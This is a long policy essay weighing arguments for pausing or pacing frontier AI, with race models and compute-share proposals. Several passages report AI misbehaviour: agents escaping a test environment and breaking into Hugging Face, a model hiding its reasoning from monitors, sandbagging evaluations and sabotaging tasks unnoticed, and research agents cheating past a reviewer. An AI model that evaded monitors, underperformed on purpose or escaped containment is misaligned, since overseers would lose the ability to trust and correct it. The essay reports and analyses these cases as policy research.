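If investment in chips stops during a pause, the overhang stops growing, and a year's pause delays AI by a full year. Belrose doubts that investment would stop, because gamers and scientists use the same kinds of chips and governments would find hardware politically harder to restrict. A short pause would probably have little effect on the supply of chips, since data centres take years to plan and build and chips that companies had already ordered would keep arriving. In a longer pause, investors would have time to cancel projects that no longer made sense.

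Methods are harder to hold back. If a rule banned only the largest training runs, researchers could keep improving their methods on smaller models and apply all those improvements to large ones when the ban ended.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for other technologies that had jumped forward in this way and found no clear case. A commenter in a forum discussion of the same title accepted land speed records as a partial example, since they caught up somewhat after an interruption, but not for long. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes something similar in the rise of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because many people already had computers and modems. Idle equipment can therefore speed up a new technology, although the web's growth didn't follow a ban. Few technologies have stopped while their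 main input kept doubling, so the lack of precedents is only weak evidence that AI wouldn't jump.

Another problem with OpenAI's version of the argument is that hurrying reduces the overhang only if it doesn't lead people to make more chips. OpenAI did hurry, and investors responded by paying for more computing power, including the stock that Epoch AI estimated at over $15 billion. Anyone who worries about an overhang has a reason to slow chip production, which OpenAI's essay did not propose.

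### Using the pause for safety work

At full speed, Gan's company uses half its compute to make AI more capable and 5 percent for safety research. If it moves the capability compute to safety during a pause, safety researchers have 11 times as much compute. Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns, so they learn only about 2.2 times as fast. A year at that pace still cuts the danger of every later model by 89 percent, compared with 64 percent in an ordinary year.

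The company can also restart slowly. Once it has four times the compute, an eighth of that compute does the work that half did before. The company could repeat its original 18-month schedule and keep the other seven-eighths for safety work and customers, so the extra chips would be an advantage.

But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match another group's guesses, and nobody has measured it. If safety research achieves nothing, extra chips don't help it. Someone would also have to enforce a slow restart just when companies are most impatient. Belrose expects politicians to end a pause hastily or haphazardly, after it has become a culture war issue.

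The think tank IFP includes this transfer of resources in its definition of pacing. Its policy would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous. If companies crossed a threshold, the policy would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. When OpenAI slowed down in 2026, The Next Web noted in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that "the compute moved rather than stopped". A regulator would need to know where the compute went, because chips that leave one risky project can go to another.

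Growing stocks of chips also make a shared pause harder to trust. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that both pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarted at once, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it restarted after two years of chip growth, it would need less than six months.

### Learning from systems that exist

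The second argument for speed is that researchers can study a safety problem only once a system has it. Belrose treats the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of accidental pause. Safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly wrote theory, much of which had little to do with the systems engineers later built. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety research came from working with its most capable models. It also planned to release weaker systems first, so that people could learn from mistakes before mistakes became disastrous.

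Later events support part of this. In 2023 Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. If development had stopped there, researchers would not have seen OpenAI's AI agents break out of a test environment in July 2026, and might have concluded that they had nearly solved alignment.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker because researchers would keep their existing systems during a pause, and those systems still do things that nobody intended. How much a pause would hold back research depends on how much researchers can still learn from today's models.

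Belrose was also optimistic because AI models are "white boxes", meaning that researchers can read and change every number inside them. Training adjusts those numbers directly, so Belrose expected training to remove a secret plan to do harm almost every time. But researchers can read billions of numbers without understanding them. Developers have relied heavily on the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, because it is easier to follow. Other AI systems can scan this text for signs of cheating or sabotage.

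In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's reasoning had become harder with GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning.

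These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide things, so they don't show that it does so on its own. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. It considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

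OpenAI discovered the problem by building and testing Astra, as an accelerationist can fairly point out, but its researchers had known about the danger for over a year. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper calling the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI. The next generation of models weakened it anyway. OpenAI released Astra with extra monitoring that takes considerable compute, and called for ways of checking models that don't depend on their written reasoning.

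Learning from each real system also takes time. Suppose researchers need nine months to find and fix a new model's main faults. If its successor arrives after a year, they finish with three months to spare. If a new model arrives every four months, two newer ones are already in use when they finish, possibly with faults the old model didn't have. So the argument gives a good reason to build the next system and then wait before building another.

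The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, much like Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", favors giving up some time now to have more once powerful systems exist. But going faster now doesn't commit anyone to slowing down later.

### AI that does safety research

Faster development might also produce AI systems that are better at safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that AI agents beat human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried AI agents on a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), part of an Anthropic research programme.

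The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and exploiting loopholes in a task. The small models had 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then posted the result for the others to build on.

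The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model's results and perfect results, across three to five tests. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also kept one test secret for each fault, and ran open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents improved all ten models, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on the secret tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the results depend on having several good tests of the same fault.

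Claude's methods also scored better than those of 28 human safety researchers, who covered seven of the faults and had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20 percent. This comparison favors the agents, because each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents made around 150 attempts and kept the best. Claude beat the best human proposal for deception by a much narrower margin of 20 percent, according to Anthropic. The agents' cost advantage is clearer, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

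Anthropic's summary is too generous in saying that the methods didn't degrade the models' other abilities. All ten repaired models scored lower than before on a test of following instructions, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. The test had so few questions that the safeguard could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The most important experiment supporting faster development had a weaker AI repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

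But Sonnet 5 was barely weaker, scoring 156 to 158 on a common index of capability. It also trained the model against the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks. So the experiment provides very little evidence about whether today's AI could align a system far more capable than itself.

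They name further obstacles. Some dangerous faults may be so new or rare that no test for them exists, which leaves the agents with nothing to improve. Other faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. An automated researcher might also cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, worked partly by reading the agents' chains of thought. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this might not be true of future models, a concern that Astra illustrates.

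The same agents could also speed up research on making AI more capable. Suppose the next model needs 30 months of human work, and making it safe needs 30 months of separate work done at the same time. If AI makes capability research five times as fast and safety research three times as fast, the model is ready after 6 months and the safety work after 10, so safety falls four months behind. Chen and colleagues expect capability research to speed up more, because researchers get clear feedback on capability more easily than on alignment. In that case, a pause would still be needed, but automated safety research would let researchers get more done during it.

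### A careful developer in front

Someone who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway may want the most careful company to build it first. In an essay OpenAI published in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalled that the company had sought far more compute from about 2017 because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world. Critics of pauses make a related argument. According to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's survey of the 2023 debate, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one would hurt them most.

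Being first doesn't make a system safer unless the leader uses its lead for safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company will launch with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if a careful one stays out. If the careful company competes, both hurry, and the careless company's risk rises to 30 percent. The careful company's risk is 15 percent if it uses its lead for safety work and 25 percent if it launches at once.

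If the careful company has an 80 percent chance of finishing first and uses its lead well, the total risk is 18 percent, slightly lower than if it had stayed out. If it launches at once instead, the total is 26 percent. If it uses its lead well but has only a 50 percent chance of finishing first, the total is 22.5 percent. The argument therefore holds only if the company is likely to finish first, doesn't speed up its rivals much, and stops even when it has a lot to lose by stopping.

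Leaders speed up their rivals. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that methods spread from the leader, and a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress this way. If the leader stops, the follower takes a year to catch up rather than six months, because it has less and less left to copy.

The leader also has to choose when to use that time. Bostrom would leave most of the delay until the end. In Gan's scenario with a racing follower, however, rules that slow the leader mainly in the late stages lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the risk for the world, because the follower can catch up when both have very capable systems. Spreading the delay over the whole period avoids much of this.

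A leading company can also set standards for the industry, good or bad. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by the looped transformer, a technique OpenAI had used in Astra. It repeats steps inside the network and can leave less of the reasoning in words. They worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read an AI's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Only a company near the frontier could lead such an effort effectively, so being there is an advantage for safety if the company uses its position this way.

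Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". He evidently doesn't think it is enough for the leading company to be careful.

### Many AIs instead of one

Verdon doesn't want a careful company, or anyone else, in charge. Writing as beff, he argues that markets detect and correct mistakes better than central planners can, because information loses accuracy as it moves up a hierarchy. If each of five layers passes on 90 percent of what matters, the person at the top receives about 59 percent. A hierarchy also has no protection against a corrupt or mistaken official at the top, who can mislead everyone below. He would like an "archipelago" of network states, communities with different rules that compete for members and money.

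If a regulator required every laboratory to use the same alignment technique and it had a hidden flaw, they would all fail together. Ten laboratories using ten different techniques would be much more likely to find the flaw, and the others could copy whichever technique worked.

But markets correct mistakes after someone has made them, so people have to survive a mistake to learn from it. Having more developers therefore helps when the damage stays local, but adds risk when one mistake could harm everyone. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 2 percent chance of making a mistake. If the mistake only bankrupts the developer, most of the ten will almost certainly survive. If it ends civilisation, the chance that at least one developer makes it is 18 percent, so a single developer with a 10 percent risk would be safer.

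A defender of competition can reply that other AI systems would contain a dangerous one before it did much damage. Belrose similarly hopes that, if progress is gradual, people could use well-tested AIs from the last generation to check each new one. Both ideas depend on no system getting far ahead of the rest. Competition at full speed could break that condition once AI builds better AI, because a small lead might turn into a large one before anyone noticed.

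The systems also have to fail in different ways. Competing companies copy one another's methods, and experts who spoke to Fortune expect them to copy Astra's design. A flaw in one system may then be a flaw in all of them. Adding more AIs doesn't reliably improve their behaviour either. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Those agents shared a goal, so the result doesn't show how rivals would behave, but it counts against the idea that having more AIs is enough to keep them honest.

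Central control can also fail in ways that can't be reversed. Belrose opposes even an effective pause, because a world government strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Verdon's objection to hierarchies is strongest against that kind of authority, which would control everything and couldn't be removed. It is weaker against a regulator with one narrow job, such as stopping companies from training systems they can't contain, as long as courts and voters can overrule it. Markets could still find the best uses for everything else and deal with mistakes that a company can survive.

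## What would a slowdown buy?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. He says the models of that period were too weak to deceive people much or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and act coherently, and sometimes do so without being asked, so he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

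Two developments persuaded Amodei to ask for a slower pace. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

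An Anthropic co-founder thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for "operational excellence", alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). To let outsiders check that companies do this, he wants independent evaluators to work inside each one with an employee's access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic committed to this at once. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

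The comparison with bacteria also raises a problem for Amodei. If researchers couldn't have learned much about today's models by studying those of 2023, they may not learn much about superintelligence by studying today's. Current models do show some of the faults that people fear in stronger ones, though. The best fixes found by Anthropic's automated researchers worked on somewhat larger models too, but superintelligence would be a much bigger jump.

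### Four ways to slow down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US government, each of which limits something different.

| Option | Example | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | Any training of more capable models |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | The compute left for capability research |
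| Lag on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | AI speeding up the creation of its successors |
| Cap on monthly risk | Each company may run a 1% existential risk per month | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The pause is the easiest option to set up, and the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap. Companies could weaken it by preparing training data in advance, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

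Minimum compute shares let companies keep earning money. But a company could ask a customer to generate training data and then buy it, so the proposal would ban such purchases. It would also require companies to publish their safety work, because regulators may not be able to tell safety research from capability research. A company that labeled capability research as safety work would then have to pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors.

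The lag keeps the newest models out of AI research, which delays when a misaligned model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its goals. The lag has the largest effect if AI is speeding up research a lot. People who doubt that AI will speed up research that much can therefore accept the rule and expect to lose little.

The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on risk would be best if governments could run it well. A company could meet the cap by withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design, even an inefficient one, and could move faster whenever it had good evidence of safety. But the people assessing the risk would have to make subjective judgements under pressure from the companies, and a hostile government could use those judgements to punish a company it disliked. Even a cap of 1 percent a month would allow an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation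 rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

### How much safety work is enough?

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling caps each month's risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The deadline allows no stage of AI development to arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might need only about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

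In his model, a company divides its growing compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research makes the models more powerful and more dangerous. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later model:

monthly danger = (danger from running the current model + danger from advancing to the next) × e^(−S)

The two dangers in brackets are state risk and transition risk. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both. The monthly danger is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At a rate of 2 a month, a catastrophe would come after half a month on average.

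Gan applies this to his scenario in which development takes 18 months at full speed once AI can automate software engineering, so the extra year gives the company 30 months. If nobody had learned anything about safety by then, just running the final model would carry a danger of 2.82 a month, and a catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety researchers must halve it about 5.8 times.

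At the usual 5 percent of compute, each month of safety work removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Using all its compute would multiply the safety compute by 20. But Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows only with the square root of compute, so learning speeds up by much less:

0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.7 times

At that speed each halving takes 2.9 months, and the company needs at least 17.2 months in total, which fits within the 30 available. If safety research were half as productive, the company would need more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Keeping both requires productivity of at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, of the value Gan assumes. A regulator who can't rule out a lower value must accept more danger, allow more delay or find a way to make the final model less dangerous.

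### Learning first

Reaching 0.57 isn't enough to show that a workable policy exists, because the 17.2 months leave no compute for building the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that reaches 0.57 and also builds the model. In this policy, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, without changing its models. Its extra chips then let it restart slowly, repeating the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its compute and using the rest for more safety work.

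This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly that level, the danger halves 2.8 times in the first year, and safety work during the next 18 months halves it another four times. The policy needs one more halving than the basic calculation because that calculation counts only the danger of running the final model, and in Gan's scenario the steps forward double the danger. If safety research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as he assumes, he can't say whether any policy works.

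If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the policy leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If its productivity is only 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance, compared with about 88 percent at full speed by Gan's formulas.

Customers would get nothing for 30 months, but they would lose only 13 percent of the value of five years' services, because better models and more compute make the later years much more valuable. A company that depended on customers for its income might not survive the 30 months. The policy is more useful as evidence that the two promises are compatible than as a practical plan.

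A regulator confident in the full productivity figure could choose a milder slowdown, with seven and a half months of only safety work, after which 39 percent of compute would go to customers. This would reduce services over five years by 4.1 percent and leave a risk of about 8 percent. Good evidence about safety research would therefore greatly reduce the services lost to a slowdown.

The monthly ceiling gives little protection by itself. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy has a much lower total risk because the danger stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

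### Guesses behind the numbers

Nobody has measured any of the key inputs. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed and a 40 percent risk under a good regime only as an example, and described itself as "highly uncertain". Gan got the 8.3 percent a month by treating the good regime as a 12-month pause and calculating how productive safety research would have to be for that pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

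So the 0.57 is a fraction of a guessed number. If the forecasters had chosen 60 percent instead of 40 for the regulated case, Gan's formulas would require at least 31 months of safety work under the same ceiling. The company has only 30, so it could not keep both promises at the assumed productivity.

The 75 percent figure matters less than it seems. Gan cites other forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed is lower and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the company must still halve the risk the same number of times, and the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same. The productivity of safety research matters much more, but existing experiments don't measure it in the right units. Anthropic's automated researchers removed a known share of certain faults in small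 models, but nobody knows how much that reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

### If safety research is weak

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can be worse than going fast, because it only adds months of state risk. In Gan's scenario, minimum compute shares that stretch development from 18 months to 30 raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 80 percent. A 21-month lag on research models raises it to about 92 percent, because the lag slows progress most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

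Some rules avoid this problem. An early pause can still help a little, as in Gan's overhang calculation. Taking compute for safety work only from customers also avoids the problem, because development stays on schedule. If the safety work is useless, customers lose some services but the risk is unchanged.

If a regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, fixed compute shares make the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain. A ceiling limits the risk, but the delay then depends on how productive the research is. A company that slowed down just enough to obey Gan's ceiling would be delayed by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. The longer delays would give a rival plenty of time to overtake it.

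Gan also tries ten versions of how safety research might work. Minimum compute shares lower the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of the ceiling ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. At least in this model, the ceiling, which the AI Futures Project prefers in principle, is therefore less reliable than the cruder minimum shares when nobody knows how safety research works.

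### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when faster progress is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. It objects that fixed compute shares mostly add time while AI is less capable. In Gan's basic scenario, pausing early works better, because knowledge gained at the start protects against every later model. A 12-month pause at the start there, with capability researchers' compute moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent. In roughly the last six weeks of development, even a pause like this does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and new knowledge can prevent little further danger.

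The answer changes if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from weaker models go out of date. Suppose that by the end, safety research is three times as productive and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies. The best pause then begins after about nine months. It leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start, so the timing matters much less than pausing at all. Bostrom's preference for a late pause depends on a far larger jump in productivity once researchers can study the real system.

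Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could take off, wrote in a forum discussion that he would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, though he called his view very tentative. He may not disagree with Gan, who starts counting only when AI can automate software engineering. Davidson also conceded that arguing about the date could be harmful if it made a pause less likely.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, adds that developers need enough time at each stage. That is a reason to doubt any plan that saves all its caution for one moment. In Gan's model, too, a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

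### Time for everyone else

People outside the laboratories could also use the time. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of July's open letter, argues that rapid change will strain social institutions that are already fragile. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, because both are slow.

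The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly considered. An extra year would help a legislature finish a bill it had already started, but it probably wouldn't be enough to write one from scratch, set up a regulator and hire people who understand the technology.

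A one-year slowdown would also prevent few dismissals. Suppose AI lets employers in some occupation do the same work with half as many people, and 4 percent of the workers retire or change careers each year. If the employers stop hiring and make the change over two years, they have to dismiss about 42 percent of the original workforce. Over three years they dismiss 38 percent, and over twelve years only 11 percent. A longer slowdown could therefore prevent many dismissals, but a short one would mainly give governments time to improve unemployment benefits and retraining.

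The benefits also depend on the kind of slowdown. If companies moved chips and staff towards wider use of existing AI, as IFP suggests, hospitals and schools could learn to use today's models before better ones replaced them. The AI Futures Project's lag has a similar advantage. The public would probably get each model before its developer could use it to speed up AI research, so people would see what it could do, and could object to it, before it helped to build the next one.

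Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that public debate takes time. Delay gives people more time to influence the outcome before they lose their bargaining power, though they may not use it.

### Is a year or two enough?

Many people who want a slowdown think Amodei is asking for far too little. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", even if AI helps with the safety research. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's scenario of what it thinks should happen, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

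Christiano thinks developers should stop improving the algorithms behind the most capable AI until security and alignment are ready for the next step, rather than until a set date, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50 percent if developers continue as fast as they can. Waiting for proof of readiness makes more sense than choosing a number of months if nobody knows how fast safety research will go, but it could mean waiting indefinitely.

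Mowshowitz doubts that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks of superintelligence acceptable, though he agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. If he's right, an extra year might make laboratories more secure without solving alignment. Better security would still make theft and escapes less likely, but it would reduce the danger by much less than Gan's 8.3 percent a month.

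### Would companies waste the time?

Other critics think companies would keep doing the same work under another name. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, and that it kept releasing products on schedule after Amodei's first essay. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that satellites could count missiles for the arms treaties Amodei takes as a model, but nobody can measure how fast AI is improving itself. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

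Evaluators inside the companies would answer part of this criticism because they could see what the chips were doing. But much AI research improves both safety and capability, and even an honest evaluator might not know how to classify it, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the work. Companies might then keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less informative about their most dangerous systems. The proposal would therefore start with a safety share of only 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it on capability, and raise it to 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to be producing real safety progress.

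Even a well-used slowdown would delay some of AI's benefits. The ChinaTalk discussion lists delayed cancer cures as a possible harm of an eighteen-month pause. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if faster AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths during the pause, about 1.5 million more people would die. Gan doesn't count those deaths separately in his 13 percent loss of services, or weigh that loss against the risk of catastrophe.

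## Can one company or country slow down alone?

A slowdown may make everyone safer, but a company that slows down alone bears most of the losses. Its customers, investors and researchers can leave for a rival. If the rival then builds a dangerous system first, the careful company will have lost them without protecting anyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies are racing to build superintelligence. A safe win is worth 100 points to the winner, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If both take care, each has an even chance of winning and nothing goes wrong. If only one hurries, it has a 90 percent chance of finishing first, but the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. If both hurry, their chances are even again and the risk is 40 percent. On average they can expect:

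| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 50, B 50 | A 8, B 72 |
| **A hurries** | A 72, B 8 | A 30, B 30 |

Whatever B does, A gains 22 points by hurrying, and the same is true for B. So both hurry and get 30 points each, although each would get 50 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The choice is a dilemma only because neither company values the other's success. If each valued a safe win by its rival at 60 points, neither would have any reason to race. Taking care would be worth 80 points against a careful rival, compared with about 77 for hurrying, and 51 against a hurrying rival, compared with 48.

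### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

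In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all the teams choose the same s and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

(s × e) ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

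If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When µ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and five teams each choose one fifth.

This table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors. At that value, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the weakest possible capability to the strongest.

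| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity makes the race more dangerous. Extra teams usually do too, except when capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. With µ at 10 and full enmity, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and at least one of five teams is probably strong.

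Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that discovers it is weak takes risks to stay in the race, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A company can therefore slow down alone by roughly as much as its lead allows, and by more if it doesn't mind who wins.

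This result complicates the case for laboratories publishing their progress. But the teams in the model learn about one another's capabilities, not their precautions, and they can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They also assume that each team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are. Real companies may underestimate the danger, in which case they would take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

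### Is the future of AI already written?

Some accelerationists think no agreement could hold for long. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom whatever barriers people put up. The essay comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

Its main evidence is that inventions appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army when the Spanish arrived, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

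These examples are good evidence that one inventor who abstains changes little. They are weaker evidence about laws, which can bind Hall and Héroult at the same time. They also come from a biased sample, because an invention that nobody pursued leaves no patent to find. And the Aztecs' history hardly shows that timing is unimportant. They had no steel or guns in 1519, and what they might have developed a few centuries later didn't help them. (That is an argument for not falling behind, which accelerationists are welcome to use.)

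Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job for nearly the same price, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think the real test is whether anyone can prevent a technology that offers quick, overwhelming benefits and has no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, and they expect such attempts to fail.

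They are right that cloning is a poor comparison, because a cloned child takes 20 years to grow up, while a better AI model can earn money within weeks. Nuclear power is a better comparison than they suggest, because a slowdown in AI would also leave people with a substitute, which is existing AI. How good a substitute it is depends on how much more the next models could do.

The history of nuclear weapons is more mixed than the essay suggests. About 80 years after the first test, nine countries have them, though many more could have built them. Treaties and pressure evidently slowed their spread without stopping it. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, which helps inspectors. The most advanced AI chips are similar in that only a few firms can make them. But an AI model, unlike uranium, can be copied onto a memory stick. In that respect AI models are more like encryption software,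 which the US government tried to restrict in the 1990s. The software spread over the internet, and the policy collapsed within five years.

The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, three years before the treaty that banned them. It could do without them because it already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which did not provide for inspections, and secretly expanded its programme.

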